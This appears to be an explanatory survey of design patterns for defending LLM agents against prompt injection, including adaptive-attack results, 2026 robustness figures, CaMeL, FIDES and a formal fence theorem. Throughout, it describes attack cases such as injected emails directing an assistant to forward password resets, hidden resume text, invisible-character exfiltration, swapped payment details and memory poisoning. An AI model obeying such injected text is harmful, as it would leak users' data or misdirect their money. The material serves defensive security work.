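# Design patterns for LLM agents that resist prompt injection: trading generality for security

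## Why would resisting prompt injection require a less general agent?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An agent is a program in which such a model also chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a calendar, sending an email, or running code. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text where the model will process it, and that text makes the model depart from its intended task.

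Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is from a stranger, who claims the woman wants her password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. If the assistant complies, the stranger can take over her accounts. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), by Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives a similar example and explains why the attack works. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they can't reliably rank those instructions by source.

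Willison took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim in the email example is the user, from jailbreaking, in which users themselves get a model to produce something its developer forbids.

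By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had shown this kind of attack, including ChatGPT and Slack. Vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by changing the software around the model to close the channel through which stolen data could leave.

That same month, fourteen researchers from Invariant Labs, ETH Zurich, IBM, Google, Microsoft and other institutions proposed basing an agent's design on such restrictions in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025). They first consider where a defence can be placed.

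### Defences in the model, the user and the system

Developers can add defenses against prompt injection in three places. In the model, they can word its standing instructions more carefully or train it on example attacks until it tends to ignore them. They can also involve the user by having the agent ask for approval before a sensitive action. In the surrounding system, they can add detectors that screen the model's inputs and outputs, or isolate the model by taking away tools while it handles untrusted data (any content an attacker may have written, such as emails, web pages or reviews).

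Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe training, prompting and detection as heuristic defenses, which often work but give no guarantee against inputs that nobody has tried. Detectors have this weakness even though they sit outside the main model, because a detector is usually a learned model that can itself be deceived, though the attacker then has to deceive two models instead of one. User approval could in theory stop many attacks, but it removes much of the automation that people wanted from an agent, and tired or overloaded people approve things they should not. Isolation need not rely on a model's or a person's judgement during an attack, because if the software has switched off the email tool, the text of an email cannot switch it back on.

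Four months later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave strong support to this low opinion of heuristic defences. It tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates (the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal) near zero. Most defence papers test against a fixed list of known attack texts or run a generic automated attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues followed the ordinary assumption in security engineering that an attacker knows the design and keeps trying, and they gave their attackers ample computing power. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and revised the best ones. One version used gradient calculations, another used reinforcement learning, and a third used evolutionary search. For a fourth kind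 of attack, the team ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart. They had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but both let through more than 95% when tested against the evolutionary search. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. Attackers succeeded against it 76% of the time when they did not know about it and 95% of the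 time when they did.

Detection is hard partly because some of the successful texts contain nothing visibly hostile. They present the unwanted action as company procedure or as a step that the user's task requires. A detector lacks the facts about the user and the company that it would need to tell whether such a sentence is an attack, and a detector strict enough to block it will also block a lot of legitimate mail.

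The percentages do not rank the twelve defences against one another, because the team followed each defence's own test procedure where it could. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly for jailbreaks. None of the twelve is an isolation design, so the study is evidence against the alternatives to the design patterns but does not test the patterns themselves. The two papers are also not independent, since Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is the corresponding author of one and a co-author of the other. Still, the team checked every successful attack by hand, and the gap between 1% and 95% is too wide to be explained by anyone's preferences.

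### Attack rates in 2026

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than those of 2025, but not completely. In March 2026 the security firm Gray Swan released the results of a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, as Dziemian (2026) reported in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The accompanying paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) was written partly by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which makes the results hard for those companies to dismiss.

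In July Anthropic published figures for its model Claude Opus 5. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within fifteen. Within fifteen attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 in working environments, where attackers could try each scenario many times. The figures below are for the model with extended reasoning on.

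| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%, in 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%, in 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%, in 0 of 129 |

An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still succeed if it is repeated. In the coding tests, roughly one attempt in 180 worked, yet the attacker got through at least once in about a third of the scenarios. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a similar pattern for that older model, with strong attacks succeeding 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, on a Gray Swan test that may not match the 2026 one.

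The results also vary widely between settings. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, let through 0.45% of attack attempts in coding and 29.7% in browsing, where attackers broke 71 of the 129 scenarios. This variation suggests that robustness is not a fixed property of a model.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on (a detector for incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls), the browsing figure for both models fell to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* has a hopeful title, but it also cites OpenAI's admission, the previous December, that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. The result reflects the model and its safeguards together, and it comes from only 129 scenarios. Zero failures in 129 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Even that estimate assumes that future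 attacks are drawn at random from the same pool, and attackers don't choose their attacks that way.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 support the same conclusion. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports failures on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, compared with 2.94% to 3.77% of those that came through tools and outside content. The Luna variant did best there and Sol worst, but on the Gray Swan benchmark Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol, so the results depend on the test as well as the model. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, or better on every injection test.

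These figures partly meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues set. Anthropic cites their paper and warns against fixed test sets, but its coding attacker learned on earlier models before being used on the new ones. That is a weaker test than an attack developed against the new model itself. Anthropic points out that its tests are harsher than real conditions in another respect, because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk discovery with each attempt. But a real attacker can also send one email to many people. If the 0.2% rate for single attempts held across a million agents, about two thousand of them would follow the attacker's instructions.

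### The thesis

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents, which are meant to carry out arbitrary tasks, are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees as long as agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. But they argue that developers can already secure application-specific agents, which are built for a fixed range of tasks, by designing the system to stay safe even when a prompt injection manipulates the model's output.

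The paper's guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted data, that data must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that can harm the system or its environment. At the least, an agent in that state must have no tool that could leak or corrupt anything. Its output also needs monitoring, since a reply can contain a link that leaks private data when someone clicks it, or text that misleads another agent that later reads it. The paper's six design patterns apply this principle in different ways, some more strictly than others.

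Some legitimate requests require an agent to let untrusted text choose its actions. For example, "do whatever my landlord asks for in this email" hands that choice to the email's author. An agent that can carry out every such request cannot also guarantee that an email's text never chooses its actions. If no model can reliably tell a landlord's reasonable request from a thief's, the designer has to give up either that ability or that guarantee. A furniture shop's chatbot that can only look up orders and file returns avoids this conflict, because nobody needs it to follow instructions in strangers' text. An agent could still accept a wide variety of requests if it decided what to do before reading anything untrusted. But it would lose the ability to change its plan in response to what it reads, which some researchers think useful agents need.

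Developers should prioritize application-specific agents that use secure design patterns and clearly define which parts of the system they trust. They should also combine patterns, because no single one is likely to cover every threat.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim about general-purpose agents is a forecast, based on the record of broken defences and an analogy with computer vision. Nasr and colleagues have since broken many more defences. In computer vision, researchers showed more than a decade ago that tiny, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mistake one object for another. These "adversarial examples" remain an unsolved problem despite years of proposed fixes.

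The analogy with image classifiers is decent but not exact. Against image classifiers, algorithms that need little computation find attacks better than any person could. Against language models, Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable, and skilled people did better than automated search. On a selected set of cases, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. Attacks on language models may therefore take more effort to find, but a defence that has survived only automated attacks has not been tested against the best attackers. In vision research, training does make classifiers robust when new attacks are optimised during training, though only against the kinds of attack used. The training-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had learned from weaker or fixed examples, so their failure does not show that every form of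 training must fail.

Neither argument proves that a general agent can't offer security guarantees, and the paper calls such guarantees only "unlikely". The low attack success rates measured in 2026 don't refute that forecast, because a low rate is not a guarantee, but they do make it matter less in practice. Willison holds that in web security a defence that catches 95% of attacks has failed. That standard is persuasive where one successful attack can empty a mailbox, but for an agent that sorts recipes, a 2% chance of a successful attack within fifteen attempts may be tolerable.

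The paper also argues that narrower agents can be secured, but it states this more strongly in the abstract than in the body. The abstract offers patterns with "provable resistance" to prompt injection, while in the body the patterns "significantly mitigate" the risk. The paper contains no theorem or experiment, and its ten case studies describe possible designs and assess in words how useful and how safe each would be. A theorem would add little for the strictest designs, since a model that never sees a piece of text cannot be misled by it. The looser patterns give useful but partial protection. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant emails the day's schedule to the user's boss, and an injection in the calendar cannot add a second email but can rewrite the body of the first. Later work provided formal proofs for some designs of this type.

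### Two simpler rules

Willison's "lethal trifecta", published a few days after he wrote about the design patterns paper, describes the same trade more briefly. It names three abilities that an agent should not have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can tell an agent with all three to fetch a secret and send it out, but removing any one prevents that theft. Willison meant the rule for ordinary users as well as developers, because people now connect tools from different suppliers to one agent. No supplier can see the combination, so design patterns don't help these users.

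Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025), which credits Willison, extends the idea beyond theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in a session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. A person or another reliable check must supervise any task that needs all three. Meta's example is an email assistant, which could read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to anything sensitive, or send only to trusted recipients unless the user approves the draft. An agent may also change its combination midway, for instance by browsing the web first and then permanently losing its outside connection before it opens internal files. Meta does not present the rule as sufficient. Users approve warnings without reading them, and some desirable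 agents, such as those that run unattended in the background, fit the rule badly.

Both rules are easier to apply than the principle of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, but less precise. Meta's rule would let an agent read strangers' text and act on the outside world unsupervised if it had no access to anything sensitive, so its protection depends heavily on what the designer counts as sensitive. The principle forbids any harmful action that untrusted data triggers, whether or not the agent has access to secrets. It is also more permissive in one respect, which allows for more useful agents. Willison and Meta count the abilities of the agent as a whole, whereas a designer who follows the principle can have one component read a stranger's email and another hold the tools, and then control what passes between them.

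## How do the six design patterns work?

### Action-selector

The simplest way to stop untrusted data from triggering an action is to keep it away from the model. In the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks one or more actions from a list the developer wrote in advance. Ordinary software carries them out and shows the user the results, which never go back to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues liken the model to a switch statement, which runs one of several prepared pieces of code depending on its input.

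The paper's example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the settings for passwords or payment details. A developer can make the pattern slightly more flexible by preparing templates, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

Such an agent can't do anything that depends on seeing a result, such as summarising an order or using one tool's output to choose the next tool. The developer also has to foresee what people will ask for. One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that finds and sorts the files on a computer. With a fixed set of commands, instructions hidden in a file can't affect it, because the model never reads the files' contents. But most of the work then goes into writing the commands, and the assistant can no longer recognise "tax-related" files by their meaning, which was the appeal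 of using a language model.

### Plan-then-execute

A model can safely be given more to read if it has already chosen its actions. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model turns the user's request into a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and from then on the agent can make only those calls. For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan has two steps:

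```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The blank is the body of the email, which the model fills in after reading the calendar. Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation containing an order to forward the whole inbox. The model may well try to obey, but it can't forward anything because the plan has no forwarding step. The stranger can't change the recipient either, because the plan already contains the address. The stranger can still manipulate only the wording of the email.

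An agent's control flow is which actions it takes, in what order, and under what conditions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the pattern as a form of control-flow integrity, which here means that untrusted data cannot add an action to the plan made from the user's request. In the formal model in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a monitor outside the language model allows or denies every call, so the protection does not depend on the language model behaving well.

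The agent loses the ability to change its plan. This may matter little for an email and calendar assistant, since text from strangers should rarely determine what the assistant does next. It matters more for an agent that answers questions from a company database. That agent can still write a query and analyse the results, but it can't notice that they fail to answer the question and try a different query. A plain list of calls also works poorly for "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", because the assistant has to search the mailbox before it knows how many emails to send, or to whom.

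### Map-reduce

If one model reads a whole folder of documents, a malicious document can affect how the model treats the others. The map-reduce pattern prevents this by giving each document its own model. The name comes from a method of spreading a large computation over many machines, in which a "map" step processes each piece of data separately and a "reduce" step combines the results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among a set of files and email them to the accounting department. If a single model read the files and could also send email, instructions in one file could direct it to open other files and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce pattern, the agent starts a separate model for each file. These models have no tools that could do harm, and each returns only a yes or no on whether its file contains an invoice. The agent gathers the files marked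 yes, and another model writes and sends the email. An attacker can still get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same thing by submitting an actual invoice.

The model that sends the email does have a powerful tool, so its safety depends on the input it receives. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the reduce step can use ordinary code, without a language model, that tolerates a few false inputs. Alternatively, it can use a model with tools if software first checks that every answer from the map step fits a strict format, such as a number. By the same reasoning, the model that sends the invoices should attach the files without reading them.

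Someone has to decide in advance what to ask of each document, and some tasks don't divide this way. In another case study, a shopping assistant reduces every product review to fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". It will miss a complaint that fits none of them, although a model can help by proposing categories before any reviews come in.

### Dual LLM

Sorting invoices takes only a yes or no, but giving John Doe a readable schedule requires free text. The dual LLM pattern handles free text by letting one model direct what happens to text it never sees. The idea comes from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023), published two years before the design patterns paper.

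Willison divides the assistant into three components. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans, and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. The quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools, and the designer should expect an attacker to take it over at any moment. The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools and passes material between the two models. The schedule task would go as follows:

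1. The privileged model requests `calendar.read(today)`. The controller reads the calendar, stores the entries under the name `$VAR1`, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to turn `$VAR1` into a readable schedule. The controller puts the real entries into that request and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model requests `email.write($VAR2, "john.doe@company.com")`.
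4. The controller replaces `$VAR2` with the stored text and sends the email.

Plan-then-execute has the model choose its actions before it reads untrusted data. The dual LLM pattern has a separate, quarantined model read that data, so the privileged model can keep choosing its actions one at a time. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out.

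The privileged model has to choose actions without seeing what the variables contain. It can send `$VAR2` to the boss, but it can't tell whether the schedule is empty or whether two meetings clash. Willison allowed one exception: if the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is a valid category and then show it to the privileged model. Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern that relies heavily on this exception. It uses a quarantined model for each document and limits the answers to ones too narrow to contain an instruction.

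Willison called his dual LLM pattern "pretty bad" in the post that introduced it. It makes the software more complicated and the assistant worse to use, and its protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still apply it in five of their ten case studies, more than any other pattern.

### Code-then-execute

The privileged model can also write out the whole procedure as a computer program before any of it runs. The schedule task then becomes three lines:

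```
entries = calendar.read(today)
schedule = quarantined_model("Lay these out as a readable schedule", entries)
email.write(schedule, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The second line calls a quarantined model, and the program's variables `entries` and `schedule` replace `$VAR1` and `$VAR2`. The pattern therefore keeps the dual LLM's division between planning and reading, and Willison considers it an improvement on that design. It also generalises plan-then-execute, because a program can express more than a list of calls. For the vacation notice, the model could write a program that counts how often each person appears in the user's recent meetings, then loops over the most frequent names to message each person. The model would not need to know any of the names beforehand.

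A program can also contain conditional branches, such as "if the quarantined model finds a meeting request, create an event". Untrusted data may then affect which branch runs, but it can't add new ones, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* explains (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026).

The model can't revise its plan in response to what happens, so it has to plan for everything that might happen. This is harder in some environments than in others. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) compared the programs that such a model wrote for two kinds of work. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, the tools have clear names and return tidy data, and the average program made about 5 tool calls and had about 4 branches. When the work was operating a computer by looking at its screen and clicking, the team had the model prepare for problems such as a cookie banner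 covering the page or a failed click, and the average program grew to about 41 calls and 40 branches. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt.

### Context-minimization

A user may also be the attacker, or may have unknowingly pasted in malicious text from a website. The other patterns offer limited protection in these cases because the agent's plan comes from the user's request. Context-minimization removes the request from the model's context, the text it reads, once the request is no longer needed.

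Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer an enormous discount. The model first translates the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, and the model writes its reply from what remains, which includes the offers but not the demand for a discount. An agent that follows the action-selector pattern can use the same step to keep the user's message from influencing its replies.

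Willison found this pattern slightly confusing, and understood it to work when none of the user's original wording can reach the text the model uses to write its reply. In a case study of a medical chatbot, a model summarises a patient's symptoms, looks for a diagnosis in a database or asks a doctor, and then explains the answer to the patient. Even if the patient's message is deleted, the summary could still contain an injection that the model copied from it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the summary as well, or forcing it into a structured form with no open-ended text. With the structured form, the reply can't respond to anything the patient said that the form doesn't record.

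### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems implement the dual LLM idea, and they differ mainly in when the planning happens. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", came out of Google DeepMind in 2025 and is the paper's example of code-then-execute. Three of its creators, Edoardo Debenedetti, Daniel Fabian and Florian Tramèr, also worked on the design patterns paper.

CaMeL plans once. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python, a widely used programming language. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe in *CaMeLoT*, an interpreter then executes the program and makes the tool calls itself. The program can call the quarantined model as it would any other function, to extract structured information from a text. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates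 this with a request to find Bob's email address in the latest email and send him a reminder, for which the program could look like this:

```
message = fetch_latest_email()
bob = quarantined_model("Which address is Bob's?", message, answer_type=EmailAddress)
send_email(to=bob, title="Reminder", text="We are meeting tomorrow.")
```

The program requires the quarantined model to return only an email address. That address could still be the wrong one, so the interpreter also tags each value with its origin and checks the tags before a tool runs. Splitting the work between two models can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing the program, so a smaller quarantined model on the user's own machine could do it, and the company that runs the privileged model would never see the user's email.

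Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, plans one step at a time. The planning model requests a tool call, the software runs it, and the model then requests the next. Before returning a result to the model, FIDES replaces the untrusted parts with variable names. For a list of emails, the model might receive the trusted fields unchanged and a name such as `#read_emails_0.subject` in place of a subject line that an attacker could have written. Willison's design hides entire tool results, whereas FIDES hides only the parts that would make the planning model's context less trusted or more confidential than it already is.

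The planning model has two ways to use what FIDES has hidden. It can send a variable to a quarantined model with a question, and FIDES stores the answer in a new variable. Or it can inspect a variable and read the contents, after which FIDES treats its further decisions as potentially under an attacker's influence and restricts what it may do. Costa and colleagues show how the two combine when a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create the calendar event:

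1. The planning model has a tool read the emails, and FIDES hides their text.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only true or false as an answer.
3. It inspects that answer.
4. If the answer is true, it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into a further variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable without reading it.

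Strictly speaking, untrusted data has now influenced the choice of an action. Costa and colleagues accept this because a single true-or-false answer is unlikely to carry an attack, and a developer can set a policy that permits it. However, they left such constrained answers out of the version they tested because most tasks in their benchmark did not need them.

A task is "data-independent" if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data are. Sending the boss a schedule is data-independent, while creating an event only if someone has asked for a meeting is not. CaMeL can handle the second kind of task only by writing both outcomes into the program beforehand. FIDES can inspect the data before choosing an action, but Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that inspecting a variable's full content limits what the agent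 can do afterwards. Neither system deals well with a request such as "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", where the untrusted text itself specifies the actions. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of both.

FIDES became an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, in May 2026, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). By default, the toolkit hides every result marked as untrusted from the main model and sends any work on it to a quarantined model, which gets one turn and no tools. If developers switch the hiding off, the main model reads the raw text and protection depends on the checks before each tool call. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes another experimental version for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, but it does not yet cover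 all tools.

### Practices for every agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend precautions for every agent, whichever patterns it uses. One is sandboxing, which means running the agent's actions in a closed environment with only the tools and network access that the task needs. This can require replacing ordinary commands. The standard `find` command, for example, can execute code on the files it finds, so an agent should get a tool that only searches. The database agent is just as useful when its code runs in a sandbox, but a programming agent becomes much less useful if the sandbox admits only trusted documentation and code.

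The paper also recommends that developers make models produce output in a strict format where possible. Software can enforce the format as the model generates text, or check the output afterwards and have the model try again if it doesn't comply. For the programming agent, the paper suggests that a quarantined model convert unfamiliar documentation into a bare description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison wondered whether even that was safe, since an attacker could name a function `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which is 29 characters long and refers to a command that deletes files without asking. A format that allows words may therefore still let an attacker include an instruction.

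Least privilege is an older rule of computer security that a program should get no more access than it needs. An agent should have at most the access rights of its user, and preferably fewer. If someone asks a company's booking assistant for a colleague's schedule on the pretext of planning a surprise party, the request fails however persuasive it is, because the assistant can't open a calendar that the user can't open. Least privilege doesn't stop an injection in a hotel's description, because the injected instructions would be carried out with the user's own rights.

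User confirmation suits tasks that are not urgent. The effort it takes depends partly on the device, since reviewing a draft email is easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite research in which experts often ignored useful advice from algorithms while lay people relied on it too heavily, so an approval step may be least effective for lay users, who need it most.

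Attribution means showing which data led to an answer or action, so that a person can check it. A shopping assistant might quote the reviews behind each advantage and drawback it lists. The quotations help users confirm that a product is easy to use, but they don't reveal when a malicious review has caused the assistant to leave out a competing product. Attribution is also hard to make reliable, and users may stop reading the quotations once checking them becomes tedious.

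## What can an attacker still do when a pattern is in place?

Suppose someone asks an agent to pay an invoice, and its plan has two steps, reading the invoice and transferring the money. An attacker who tampers with the invoice can't add a third step, but can replace the supplier's bank account number with their own. The agent then follows its plan exactly and pays the attacker. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that persist from one request to the next, uses a similar example to show that such an attack needs only a false value, not a malicious instruction.

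This agent has control-flow integrity, because untrusted data added no action to its plan, but it lacks data-flow integrity. An agent's data flow is how values, such as a recipient or an amount, pass from one step to another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) defines data-flow integrity to mean that untrusted data can't set the security-critical values of an action or choose between the plan's branches. Most of the six patterns protect the control flow but leave at least part of the data flow unprotected.

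### Email, resumes and diagnoses

The email assistant described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues can still be manipulated in many ways when a pattern is in place. If the user asks it to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants, plan-then-execute limits it to reading the email, searching the mailbox and sending one reply. But hidden text in the email can make it search for something more sensitive and encode the result in the reply with invisible characters. An attacker may also influence who receives a message. If the assistant infers the user's "regular collaborators" from recent meetings, a stranger who sends enough invitations could end up on the list.

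The dual LLM pattern doesn't solve this, because the quarantined model still writes the reply and may have private emails in its context. It could also ask the user's colleagues to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, or plant another injection for their assistants to read. A user who reviews each draft will probably notice a wrong recipient but can easily miss invisible characters.

An attacker can do less in resume screening. An applicant can hide instructions in white text on a resume, telling the model to call them the best candidate or to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. With map-reduce, each model returns only a score or a few fixed facts about one resume, such as years of experience, and the agent ranks the results. The hidden text can raise the applicant's rank but can't affect how the other models read the other resumes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point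 out that a particularly good-looking resume would have the same effect. That comparison is a little generous, because a recruiter can see and question an exaggerated claim but can't see white text.

In medical diagnosis the likely attacker is the patient, who might want the chatbot to produce something absurd that appears to come from a doctor. A free-text summary of the symptoms can still carry an injection. A doctor who reads the summary would notice an obvious attack, but not one written in invisible characters. A rigid form with no open-ended answers prevents both. The patient can still claim a symptom they don't have, as they could to a human doctor.

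### Narrower answers

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model pass the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. None of these can express a command that the developer didn't write. A score from 0 to 10, for example, has only eleven possible values, while the body of an email can contain practically anything. The design also caps how many values can pass at once, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

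Jacob and colleagues built a shopping agent that reduces each product review to two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. A review that contains an instruction to buy the product can at most get a high score. The attack success rate fell to zero in all three agents they built, which handle shopping, scheduling and bug fixing. However, they count only injected instructions as attacks, so their claim doesn't cover a fake review that contains no instructions and gets a 10 for its content.

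The width of the channel can also vary. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and sends compact hints to another that acts, and the size of the hints sets the balance between security and usefulness. The design did well in tests but has no formal guarantee. Even when the channel carries only a yes or no, the narrowest useful answer, an attacker may still be able to choose which one it carries, and this matters a great deal if "yes" leads to a bank transfer.

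### Revoking tools in time

Proving that an agent resists prompt injection requires first defining a successful attack. Under the strictest definition, an attack succeeds if anything the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. But if Alice told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, sending it to an attacker would count as a successful attack, even though the assistant did what she asked.

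Dongol instead compares each agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never follows instructions in untrusted data. An agent is "relatively secure" if every difference in the user's data that an injection reveals is one the attacker could also have found by sending the reference agent some other input. If an injection makes Alice's assistant send her calendar, the assistant is still relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send it too. The assistant is not relatively secure if the injection makes it add her password-reset code, because no email could make the reference agent do that.

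Dongol's main result concerns a "fence", a monitor that takes away every tool an injection could call at the moment the agent first reads untrusted data. The fence theorem states that any plan run behind a fence is relatively secure, under these conditions:

- The agent never gets the fenced tools back.
- Each injection is a single tool call.
- The model may obey an injection at any point, but it doesn't decide when by looking at secret data or at the monitor's responses.
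- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
- The run eventually ends. (For a run that never ends, the theorem also requires that the model can't go on obeying injections forever.)

The proof relies on the monitor silently refusing each injected call, which makes the agent look to the attacker like a reference agent that has paused briefly. Isabelle, a proof-checking program, verified the theorem and the other results, using proofs written partly by Claude Code.

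The timing of a restriction on an agent's tools is critical. For example, three small agents each have a tool for sending messages and a plan that includes a "lock" step, which disables the tool.

- **Late fence.** The agent reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and then locks. Between the last two steps, an injection in the email can send the secret.
- **Middle fence.** The agent locks after reading the email but before reading the secret. The secret is safe, but an injection can still send whatever was already in the agent's memory, such as data from an earlier session.
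- **Early fence.** The agent locks before it reads the email, so an injection never has a working tool to call.

Restoring the agent's tools is also risky. In a reported attack on ChatGPT, a malicious page stored an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory, and later conversations loaded it. A fence that restores the tools at the start of each conversation fails against this attack unless it also treats the memory as untrusted data. An attacker can exploit user approval too. If Alice approves only the use of the sending tool, an injection can use that approval to send its own message before her reply goes out. If she approves the exact message, the injection can't send a different one, though the timing of the reply may still reveal some information.

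A fence makes an agent less useful, since an agent that has lost its sending tool can't answer the email it has just read. The theorem doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent loses the tool too, so even a monitor that refused every call would pass the test.

### Labels on data

An agent that has to send something after reading untrusted data needs a finer check than a ban on all sending. CaMeL and FIDES label values by their origin, and a policy can then forbid a tool from acting on values with certain labels. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. The user wanted both actions, but the report may contain sensitive data that the agent came across while debugging. The paper proposes marking such data when the agent reads it and blocking any call that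 would send it to an unauthorised destination.

Dongol tested what labels add to a dual LLM agent. The agent reads Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, has the quarantined model write a reply, and sends it. Without labels, the agent leaks the notes because an injection can make the quarantined model quote them. With labels in the style of CaMeL, the reply counts as private because the model had the notes when it wrote it, so the monitor blocks it. This agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, unless the attacker can see the contents of blocked messages, but it can't send legitimate replies either.

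A third version has the same labels and still leaks. Its plan sends the quarantined model a question, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants in the original plan, so either message passes the check. But an injection can make the quarantined model's answer depend on what is in the notes, and the attacker then learns one fact about them from the number that arrives. The labels track the data but not the condition that determines which message is sent. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values by such conditions, but Dongol did not model it.

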